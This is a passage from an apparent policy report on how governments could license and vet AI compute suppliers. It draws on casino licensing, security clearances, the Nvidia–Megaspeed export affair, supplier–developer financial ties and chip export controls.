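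The applicant pays for these checks by the hour and in advance. Estimates run from $50,000 for a simple company to well over $1 million for one with many owners. New Jersey also bills applicants for its investigators' time. The largest AI suppliers could easily afford this. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'*, so it takes in $1 million in a little over a minute.

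Applications in Nevada go through two bodies. The Gaming Control Board, which has three full-time members and 400 budgeted staff positions according to its *Informational Report* (2026), questions the applicant at a public hearing and makes a recommendation. The Nevada Gaming Commission, which has five part-time members, then decides, and it can overrule a recommended denial only by a unanimous vote. Applicants have to prove their own suitability, and a court will not review a denial. New Jersey also puts the burden on applicants, who must show their honesty and financial soundness by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case.

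Grounds for denial in Nevada include links to organised crime or other unsuitable people, poor business ethics, untruthful or late answers, and past regulatory violations "whether intentional or not". Every large cloud provider would have past violations to explain, so a regulator that applied this last ground literally could not license any of them.

Regulators keep checking licence holders after granting the licence. New Jersey makes suppliers show every five years that they still qualify. In Nevada, the Board brings cases against licensees, and the Commission decides them and can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence. Regulators usually remove the person and leave the business open. Steve Wynn resigned from Wynn Resorts in February 2018 after allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denied. A year later Nevada fined the company $20 million because executives had failed to investigate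 them, but the company kept its licence. New Jersey used similar pressure in 2010, when MGM agreed to sell its half of the Borgata casino because of its business partner in Macau.

### How Nevada treats cloud providers

Nevada has already vetted Amazon Web Services, one of the largest suppliers of compute to frontier AI, which registered with the Nevada Gaming Control Board in late 2023 so that it could serve casinos. The rules it accepted appear as struck-out text in the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Proposed Amendments to Regulation 5* (2026). A cloud provider had to register and then get written approval for its services. It had to be the only operator of its equipment, follow international information-security standards, and have no access to the casino's software or data. The Commission could also order the provider, or certain people associated with it, to apply for a finding of suitability.

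Some cloud firms rent space in other companies' data centres, and Board staff had found a reputable provider whose landlords would not register, according to Vixio, a gambling-industry news service. Nevada responded by letting providers ask for a waiver. In *Comments to Proposed Amendments to NGC Regulations 5.240 and 5.242*, Okerberg (2025) complained on Amazon's behalf that the company had to submit each new service and location for approval, and backed a proposal to end both that duty and registration.

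Nevada's January 2026 draft would let a casino use any cloud provider whose facilities and services met the security standards. The casino would have to check this itself and keep the evidence, and regulators could inspect the facility on request. The state would keep its technical test for cloud providers but stop vetting the companies. Because Nevada's regulator has 70 years' experience with character checks, this is fairly strong evidence against using them on large, well-known cloud providers. The evidence applies less well to frontier AI developers, because a casino can switch away from Amazon more easily than Anthropic can, and a casino's betting records are less valuable to a foreign government than the weights of a frontier model.

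### How long it takes, and how often firms have to repeat it

Nevada's full investigation takes from six months to more than a year. The Indiana Gaming Commission's *List of Licensed Suppliers* (2026) gives each supplier's application and licensing dates. Aces Up Gaming, which makes card shufflers and table games, applied in August 2022, received a temporary licence three months later and a permanent one after almost 13 months.

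The list gives application, temporary licence and permanent licence dates for 21 suppliers that applied in 2019 or later. Their median wait for a permanent licence was about thirteen and a half months. The shortest was under 11 months, and NeoGames, a software firm, waited three years. The median wait for a temporary licence was 33 days, and two firms got theirs on the day they applied. Most suppliers can therefore sell for about a year before Indiana finishes investigating them. Permanent licences could take far longer in the 1990s. The United States Playing Card Company got its temporary licence in 1995 and its permanent one in 2010.

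The list includes only firms that hold a licence today, so it cannot show how many gave up. It also includes landlords such as VICI Properties, which leases out casino buildings and received a permanent licence in 12 weeks. If Indiana's approach were applied to AI, the property companies that lease buildings to cloud providers would also need licences.

A supplier that sells nationally has to repeat the process with many states and tribes. About 240 tribes run casinos, in 29 states, and each has its own regulator. California's agreements with its tribes generally require a tribe's gaming agency to license anyone who sells the tribe at least $25,000 of gambling equipment or services in a year, and the supplier also needs a suitability finding from the state. California has more than 60 tribal casinos, so a slot-machine maker could need dozens of licences there alone. Aristocrat, one of the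 largest slot-machine makers, has reported holding licences in more than 300 jurisdictions worldwide.

Regulators can reduce, but not eliminate, the work of background checks by relying on each other's. Many gaming regulators accept the same personal history form. California's agreements with tribes also let a tribe rely on a state gaming licence, or on the state's clearance of the same supplier for another tribe, instead of doing its own background investigation. The tribe still issues its own licence and can refuse to do so. Governments that licensed compute suppliers could share investigations in the same way, though the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan would each have to trust the others' investigators with very sensitive files.

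### Vetting for security clearances

An American defence contractor that needs access to classified information must obtain a facility clearance, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor its application. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company, including its foreign owners and debts, and investigates its most important managers. The senior manager, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must hold personal clearances. Other directors and executives can go without one if the board formally bars them from classified material.

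The government pays for the investigations. A manager fills in a form that covers up to ten years of addresses, jobs, finances and foreign contacts, and officials assess the answers against 13 published guidelines, including ones on foreign influence, money problems and personal conduct. Automated checks of criminal and financial records continue after approval. Cleared people must also report certain events, including foreign travel and close or intimate relationships with foreign nationals.

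Casino investigators look mainly for dishonesty and hidden money, while security clearance officials look for disloyalty and anything a foreign government could exploit. The clearance officials' concerns are closer to what a regulator would fear from someone with access to model weights. A company that loses its clearance loses its classified work but can keep its other business, so the government can revoke a clearance without destroying the company. The state could limit the sanction on a cloud provider in the same way by requiring clearance only for the data centres that hold frontier models.

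### The Nvidia and Megaspeed affair

In late 2026 Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company that allegedly helped provide restricted chips to China, showed what can happen when nobody has a duty to vet either side of a sale. Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

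The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company in May 2025. In June, its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang, who is no relation to Jensen Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises the joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments that gives these dates. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the statement announced no charges against the company or Alice Huang.

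On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive. Officials disagree about the evidence, and MeriTalk reported that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not decided whether she was a spy. China calls the accusation groundless. Megaspeed says that it obeys American export law and that Huang left the company in August 2025 (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

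Suppose a chip maker's chief executive acknowledges an affair on 8 November and resigns on 12 November. On 17 November the board's chair says the board does not intend to bring him back, but it reinstates him on 23 November after the president and vice president press the directors to do so.

Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he never gave Alice Huang confidential information, did not believe she was a spy and received no warning about her from the government. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He conceded that he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics "clearly enough, until recently".

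Under questioning, Jensen Huang said smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China and acknowledged that Megaspeed may have been smuggling in 2025, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. In November 2025 he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found no diversion. He testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed in 2024 but could not recall when he heard about the sales ban, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Lawmakers said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contradicted him in closed House sessions that week. One told reporters that Teter said Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job in government relations in China, a request Jensen Huang had not mentioned to lawmakers the day before. Nvidia declined to comment, according to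 KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

The board's inquiry is narrower than a licensing investigation would be. Independent directors and outside lawyers are examining whether a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang. Nvidia has not said that they are also examining separate reports about his conduct at work, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). Several directors have known him for decades. Three joined in 1993, the year Nvidia was founded, and a fourth in 1997, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026). None has national security experience, according to Semafor reporting relayed by IBTimes UK. The board has since set up a committee on national security and export controls, and Nvidia is creating a chief compliance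 officer post.

### The dispute over the Entity List

Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November, the day of Huang's reinstatement and 17 months after Nvidia's own ban on the company. American companies now need a licence to export to Megaspeed, and officials will probably refuse one. Commerce also listed Megaspeed's parent, four subsidiaries and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba company that had a financial arrangement with one of them. Alibaba says listing Apex was a mistake and Apex never diverted restricted chips, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

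Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained ten days earlier that four agencies had wanted the listing for months but "Commerce has the pen", a remark quoted in RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). Formally, Commerce cannot block a listing alone. According to a Federal Register notice, a committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury can add a name by majority vote. But Commerce chairs the committee, and the other agencies can outvote it only if the question comes to a vote.

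House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick affected his decisions. This remains an allegation, and Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Nevada tries to prevent such suspicions by forbidding members of its Gaming Control Board and Gaming Commission to hold any direct financial interest in gambling.

Officials and experts also dispute what Megaspeed's listing achieves. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that Commerce had left out a designation needed to catch chips made in Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the gap probably matters only for weaker ones.

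The delay matters more here. A company can buy freely until the government puts it on the Entity List, so the law did not specifically bar sales to Megaspeed while the government hesitated. Under an entity licence, Megaspeed would have had to wait for approval before it could buy.

### Which checks would have caught what

Alice Huang became managing director of Megaspeed in March 2023. If the company had applied for a licence then, a regulator working at Nevada's speed would have decided between autumn 2023 and mid-2024. Megaspeed's assets grew about ninetyfold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, on 2024 revenue of $294 million, according to the Associated Press. An investigator tracing funds would have asked who was paying for the chips, and would probably have found the arrangement with Apex. That might not have justified refusing a licence, since Chinese companies could legally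 rent many chips abroad until the rule of November 2026, but it would at least have alerted the government to the relationship two years earlier. With a temporary licence issued after a month, as in Indiana, Megaspeed would have kept buying chips throughout the review.

Company records list Alice Huang as a director only from March to November 2023, yet federal agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025. A check based on the register of directors would have missed her after November 2023. Nevada's test for public companies covers anyone who performs the functions of a chief executive, whatever their title, and a compute licence should use the same test.

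**Inspecting the data centre.** Huang testified that Nvidia's ban followed a visit at which some Megaspeed employees did not want Nvidia staff to examine their systems. Nvidia learned more from that visit than from any questions it is known to have asked about Megaspeed's managers. A regulator with a right of entry could have made the same visit in 2023 or 2024, and could also have traced the chips to Megaspeed's customers. Huang blames the smuggling on companies several sales removed from Nvidia, and investigating Nvidia's own executives would not have uncovered it.

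**Reporting after licensing.** A one-off background check on a supplier's chief executive cannot detect a relationship that begins later. A continuing duty to report, like the one on people with security clearances, could reveal it. If an executive reported a relationship with someone who runs a customer's business, a compliance officer could keep the executive out of every decision about that customer, and counterintelligence officials could warn the executive of any risk.

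Someone who hides a relationship from his board may well hide it from a regulator too. The reporting duty would still be useful, because failing to report is far easier to prove than espionage. A casino regulator can act on an omission without deciding whether Alice Huang worked for China, a question on which the government is divided.

In November 2026 a licensing commission would also have questioned Huang in public, with a transcript, before he returned. But if the same rules had made him prove his own suitability, with no appeal to a court, an unproven intelligence report could have ended his career even if he were innocent. A fair scheme would need a judge with access to classified evidence, which Nevada has never had to provide.

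### Testing people and testing technology

Nevada set up its Board in 1955 to drive criminals out of the casinos, and suitability rules work well for that purpose. A gangster who owns a casino is dangerous because of who he is. His record and associates are good evidence of what he will do, tracing his money can expose him, and revoking his licence removes the danger. A hostile government that used a front company to buy chips would look much the same to an investigator, so these methods suit a case like Megaspeed.

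Background checks do little to guard against poor security or supply interruptions, which can happen even at a firm run by honest people. A long personal investigation might even do some harm if it persuaded the public that a licensed supplier was safe.

Casino regulators examine the technology separately from the people who supply it. Nevada's Gaming Control Board has its own laboratory because an honest manufacturer can still build a faulty slot machine. A compute regulator could likewise have one team vet owners and managers and another inspect data centres, and require a supplier to pass both tests. The two tests need not cover the same firms, though. Nevada's draft rule for cloud providers keeps only the technical test, while a little-known buyer of billions of dollars' worth of chips should face both.

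## Financial disclosure: owners, cross-investments and debts

A regulator needs a supplier's ownership records, loan agreements and largest contracts to judge who could put pressure on the firm and whether it would survive a bad year. Background checks can show whether the supplier's managers are honest, but they reveal much less about these risks.

A licensing authority would want to know a supplier's beneficial owners because a company registered in Delaware or Singapore can belong to anyone. Foreign control can also arise without shares. A foreign bank that can call in a loan, or a foreign customer that buys a third of the output, may have more influence than a shareholder with 10%. The authority would also want to know about guarantees between suppliers and developers because they shift one firm's losses onto another, sometimes years after the guarantee was made.

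A supplier's dependence on one customer is also a concern. When the cloud provider CoreWeave went public in March 2025, it disclosed that 62% of its 2024 revenue came from Microsoft. A provider that dependent would struggle to refuse its customer anything, and would be in serious trouble if the customer left.

### What American law already requires

Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when a single customer accounts for 10% or more of their revenue, but accounting rules let them leave out the customer's name. For the quarter ending in July 2025, Nvidia reported that two buyers, "Customer A" and "Customer B", together accounted for 39% of its revenue. Even the names might not have identified the final users, since some of the firms that Nvidia invoices only assemble servers.

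Listed companies must also publish any contract on which their business substantially depends. Since 2019 they have not needed the SEC's prior approval to black out immaterial terms that they treat as confidential. They must describe dealings worth more than $120,000 with their directors, executives and any holder of more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Investors whose stake passes 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report the stake themselves.

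The 5% rules would probably not cover the most important investors in Anthropic, the suppliers that hold its non-voting shares. Anthropic described their stakes in its prospectus anyway, but it might lawfully disclose less in later annual reports. According to the cover page of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares generally become voting shares when a supplier sells them to an unrelated buyer, so a regulator that ignored them could later find that a new owner holds the votes.

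**Foreign-ownership forms.** A defence contractor that needs a facility clearance files Standard Form 328, a list of ten questions about foreign interests. The contractor must report foreign holdings of 5% or more in any class of its shares, voting or not, as well as foreign directors, debts to foreigners, and shares that a nominee holds for someone else. It must also say whether any foreign customer provided 5% of its revenue, or all foreign customers together 30%.

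A "yes" leads officials to look further but does not disqualify a firm. They may require, for example, that American citizens hold a foreign owner's votes on its behalf. Nvidia would have to answer yes to the 30% question, since more than half of its revenue in the year to January 2025 came from customers with billing addresses outside the United States. This form is the best existing model for a supplier licence because it covers debt and customers as well as shares. Big cloud providers that do classified work already file it, but the government uses it only in its role as their customer.

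**Beneficial-ownership registers.** The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control over them. The Treasury expected reports from about 32 million companies. In March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States. That left only foreign companies registered to do business there, fewer than one in a thousand of the original number, and they do not have to name their American owners.

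The law had always exempted listed companies and large employers, so the retreat made no difference to what Nvidia or Amazon must report. It does affect the newly created companies with no staff that suppliers and developers increasingly use to hold chips. The register was meant to cover this sort of company. The remaining duty would have covered Megaspeed, whose accounts raised obvious questions about who was paying, only if it had registered to do business in an American state.

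### Private and foreign suppliers

A private company that sells no bonds to the public can usually avoid the SEC's reporting rules. When it raises money privately, it may have to file a short notice that gives the amount but not the investors' rights. Outsiders knew little about who owned Anthropic until it prepared to list its shares. Google's 14% stake became public in March 2025 only through documents in an unrelated antitrust case.

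OpenAI has confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it will not go public in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Its obligations are therefore visible mainly in the filings of its listed suppliers, which are a poor substitute for a public prospectus. The newsletter capefearadvisors observed that Anthropic's two largest cloud deals appeared in Google's and Amazon's filings only within a larger total or under a vague description. Smaller deals were easier to find because the suppliers had named them.

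Foreign suppliers vary in how much they disclose. TSMC is listed in New York and files annual reports with the SEC, though the rules for foreign companies are lighter. Samsung reports to regulators in South Korea. A private data-centre company in Singapore or the Gulf may publish almost nothing that an American official could check. A licensing law could fill these gaps by requiring the same financial form from every supplier above a certain size, including private and foreign ones. The licence would give the regulator leverage that the SEC lacks over foreign firms, because a supplier that refused to file could not sell to the developers.

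### Who owns what, and who has promised what

The table shows the main financial ties between suppliers and the two largest independent developers. The figures for OpenAI come from the companies' announcements and securities filings, except for Nvidia's guarantees, which ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) describes. The figures for Amazon, Google and Broadcom come from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported by Hindustan Times and UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates the Microsoft and Nvidia investments in Anthropic to 18 November 2025.

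| Supplier | Developer | Financial tie | What the developer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025 | $250 billion of cloud services |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion of shares, agreed in February 2026; guarantees of up to $105 billion on leases | Nvidia systems, with 10 gigawatts planned in 2025 |
| AMD | OpenAI | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares, October 2025 | 6 gigawatts of AMD chips |
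| Amazon | Anthropic | About $18 billion invested, up to $15 billion more | At least $110 billion of cloud services |
| Google | Anthropic | About $23 billion invested, up to $20 billion more | At least $114.5 billion of cloud services |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion of cloud services |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $10 billion | Nvidia chips, mostly through cloud providers |
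| Broadcom | Anthropic | Up to $42 billion of convertible notes; guarantee of up to about $43 billion | $161.2 billion of equipment leases |

In the AMD deal, the supplier gives its customer a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, here one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it buys more AMD chips and as AMD's share price rises. The last stage requires a share price of $600, at which the full 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. In effect, AMD is offering a discount on its chips that its other shareholders pay for, and the discount grows if the deal raises AMD's share price.

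Several suppliers have stakes in competing developers. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft and Nvidia back both OpenAI and Anthropic. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of its shares in a private placement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That was nearly a quarter of the $107.3 billion raised. Anthropic's shareholders now include its suppliers at almost every step from chip manufacturing to cloud computing.

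None of the suppliers that have invested in Anthropic controls it. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. A licensing rule that required disclosure only of voting control would therefore show no supplier influence at Anthropic, even though Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study

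American officials have already read some of these contracts. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over documents about their partnerships. It did so under its power to study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. A year later, its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

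The staff found that the cloud companies had acquired significant equity and rights to a share of revenue. Some also had rights to be consulted on the developer's decisions, or terms that limited its dealings with competitors. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. The partners also shared sensitive information, including technical details and financial results. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch providers, and for other AI companies to get computing power and engineers.

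The study did not accuse the companies of breaking the law, and two of the five commissioners objected to the part that speculated about effects on competition. It did not cover chip makers, since Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom received no orders, and it predates most of the deals in the table. But it shows that an agency can compel private companies to produce these contracts even without a licensing regime, and a licence would make this a regular duty instead of a one-off request.

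### Following Amazon's money

Amazon and Anthropic are the clearest example of a circular deal, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys from it.

1. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and doubled that to $8 billion in 2024. Google invested at about the same time, and Anthropic spent much of the first $6 billion from the two on their clouds, as Muppidi and Huang, in *Future in motion*, reported.
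2. In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's technology over ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).
3. Amazon pays $15 billion of the further money in instalments of $5 billion, each released when Anthropic reaches an agreed amount of computing capacity. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* gives these terms and puts the amount invested so far at $13 billion. Bloomberg's count of $18 billion probably includes one more payment, since both counts reach the same maximum of $33 billion.
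4. If Anthropic's spending falls short of the $110 billion minimum by April 2036, it must pay Amazon the difference. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract.

If Amazon invests the full $33 billion and Anthropic spends the minimum, Amazon's money could cover 30% of the purchases. The other $77 billion would have to come from Anthropic's customers, lenders and other investors. Spread evenly over ten years, the minimum is $11 billion a year, so the $5 billion from April would cover about five and a half months of purchases.

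Amazon also earns money by selling access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to its own cloud customers and keeping a fee. Reuters calculated in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that Amazon and Google together kept about 16 cents of every dollar of such sales in 2025. Amazon records Anthropic's cloud spending as revenue and any increase in the value of its stake in Anthropic as a gain. In the third quarter of 2025, that gain added $9.5 billion to Amazon's pre-tax profit.

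A regulator would not learn much about this deal from ownership percentages. Bloomberg calculated Amazon's economic stake at roughly 9%. Amazon also held $6.2 billion of notes that it could convert into 1.84 billion shares, or another 11% of the company. At the offer price of $83, those shares would be worth about $153 billion. The companies' agreement caps Amazon's holding at 12%, but Amazon can waive the cap. A disclosure form should cover both a supplier's current stake and the stake it could have after exercising all its rights.

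These arrangements are not necessarily harmful. Suppliers have long lent customers money to buy their products, and Anthropic, which had revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, has plenty of customers who are not its investors. But if Anthropic did badly, Amazon would lose the value of its stake and one of its largest cloud customers at the same time. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025) noted the comparison with the dot-com bubble and quoted a JPMorgan strategist, Stephanie Aliaga, who thought AI spending had stronger capital behind it but still called the worry reasonable. A regulator would need the contracts to judge how much of a supplier's reported demand the supplier had funded itself.

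### Guarantees that may never cost anything

Suppliers now also promise to pay if a developer cannot. In a $63 billion deal from October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom must pay the difference.

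Suppose Anthropic defaulted with $50 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion. Broadcom would owe $16.25 billion, the difference between $36.25 billion and $20 billion. The lenders would lose the remaining $13.75 billion. The worst case for Broadcom is about $43 billion. The resale price is uncertain because Google's TPUs, which Broadcom produces, have fewer potential users than Nvidia's chips, as a credit analyst at the ratings agency KBRA pointed out.

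Anthropic can also pay some of its lease bills by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom, at 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. Broadcom could become a much larger shareholder when Anthropic's revenue was falling short, and a licence application filed a year earlier would not show the larger stake.

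Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI are larger, covering its 20-year leases on nine buildings in Ohio that will contain only Nvidia systems, with some exceptions. Each guarantee starts when a building is ready, the first in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year. Nvidia's exposure peaks at $105 billion, then falls as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia says it has not yet paid out on any of its guarantees. It can probably afford some losses, but its income depends on the same small industry. Large cloud and technology companies provided just over half of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

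### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. A year earlier, the Bank had expected outside investors, mostly lenders, to provide about half the money for AI infrastructure.

The Bank of England put the potential exposure of the largest cloud companies at just over $4 trillion. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists these companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. The total includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as ordinary debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The companies will meet most of these obligations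 from their normal income, so the total is not a forecast of losses.

Much of the difficulty comes from companies created for a single project. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* reports the Bank of England's concern that large cloud companies support these companies through leases, purchase agreements and guarantees that do not appear on the cloud companies' own balance sheets. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a cloud company could honour all its commitments at once. Columbia Business School professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh made a similar point about supplier guarantees, which may make each loan safer for the lender but concentrate risk in the wider financial system.

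This is a better argument for disclosure than for licensing. A central bank worries about lenders and markets, and no licence condition on Broadcom would make Anthropic more likely to pay. But a single regulator with records of every large supplier's guarantees and leases could add them up and notice if, for instance, four companies had all promised to rescue the same customer.

### Confidential filing or publication

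A regulator could keep this information confidential or publish it. Anthropic did both as it prepared to go public. It submitted a draft prospectus confidentially to the SEC on 1 June 2026, so that officials could review it before the public saw it. By the end of September, Reuters had obtained a copy and reported at least $518 billion of planned computing spending over a decade. The public version of 26 October described the commitments but withheld the total, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic published a figure of $895.4 billion a week later and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

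About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion, and it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover the year's commitments almost twice. Investors could not have made this comparison in October, before the figures were published. The offering still sold above its planned price range afterward, so publishing them did no obvious harm, though one popular share sale is limited evidence.

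The case for secrecy is stronger for particular contract terms. A competitor that knew the prices could bargain better with the same supplier. Delivery dates and the number of chips ordered could reveal when a developer planned to train its next model, and the chips' location would be useful to spies. The law forbids the FTC to publish trade secrets, which may be one reason companies gave it documents they would have fought to keep from the public.

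Publishing a regulator's doubts about a cloud provider's solvency could also make the provider insolvent, because lenders might refuse to renew its loans. Bank supervisors keep their ratings of individual banks secret partly for this reason. According to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026), the Bank of England reported that some private credit funds were already becoming choosier about AI projects, and that stress at one firm can affect financing for others. But lenders who cannot tell a strong firm from a weak one are more likely to avoid both, which argues for giving them better information before a crisis.

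Privacy matters more for individual owners than for companies. In 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down a rule that opened ownership registers to the general public, finding that it interfered too much with owners' private lives. Britain still publishes its register. A supplier regulator could withhold the names of small private shareholders from the public, in line with the European ruling, and publish the names of owners with more than 25%.

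If the filings are secret, oversight also depends entirely on the official who reads them. Journalists and analysts worked out most of what the public knows about these deals, and if an agency overlooked or ignored a dangerous guarantee that nobody else had seen, nobody could question it. Nvidia has published the maximum size of its guarantees, when they start and how they decline, apparently without losing business. This suggests that the regulator could publish each supplier's stakes in developers, including unexercised rights, along with the total of its guarantees and the names of customers above 10% of revenue. It could keep prices, delivery schedules and site details confidential, and read the full contracts itself.

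No existing form covers when a developer's computing contracts allow a pause for safety reasons, or what the pause would cost. An opinion article in Common Dreams, written before Anthropic's shares went on sale, raised the question of whether these contracts would let developers pause without a penalty. Anthropic's minimum payments to its cloud providers, for example, would continue during a pause. A short published summary of each contract's pause terms would reveal no prices, and a safety regulator could use it to estimate how expensive its own orders might be.

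The same article proposed that Congress require a federal licence for share sales by frontier developers, because the SEC can delay an offering but cannot stop one on the ground that the business is dangerous. Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that no regulator has "approved or disapproved of these securities". A supplier that reported a worrying foreign lender or a reckless guarantee would have fully complied with the disclosure rules. A licensing regulator could act on the report, for example by requiring the supplier to repay the loan or limit its guarantees before selling to a frontier developer.

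## How export licences control chip and cloud suppliers

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods, software and technology that leave the United States and still applies when foreign owners resell them. BIS licenses transactions without deciding whether the seller is suitable.

### How an export licence works

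Before shipping a product, an exporter looks it up on BIS's control list. Nvidia's data-centre chips come under entry 3A090, and the servers that contain them under 4A090. A chip falls in the most tightly controlled part of 3A090 if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more, and some less powerful chips do too if they pack their computing power into a small area. The controls also cover chips made in Taiwan, because TSMC uses American tools and software and BIS claims jurisdiction over what those tools and software produce.

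The exporter then checks the destination. Advanced chips need a licence for export to about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Germany and Japan are not among them, so Nvidia can usually ship there without a licence.

Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any firm that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls these "Restricted Countries" and lists 24 besides Macau, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the requirement by buying through a German subsidiary. BIS restated this on 31 May 2026 because an earlier policy change had left it in doubt, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered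 Entities* (2026) explains.

A sale to an acceptable buyer may still need a licence because of what the buyer will do with the product, known as the end use. BIS has long controlled uses connected with weapons and military intelligence. In May 2025 it warned suppliers that a cloud provider's training of models for Chinese firms was a sign of such a use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

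Many of these controls apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden user or use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that this includes being aware that such a user or use is highly probable. An exporter who sees a "red flag", such as a freight company named as the final customer, has to investigate before shipping, and one who ignores it can be as guilty as one who knew.

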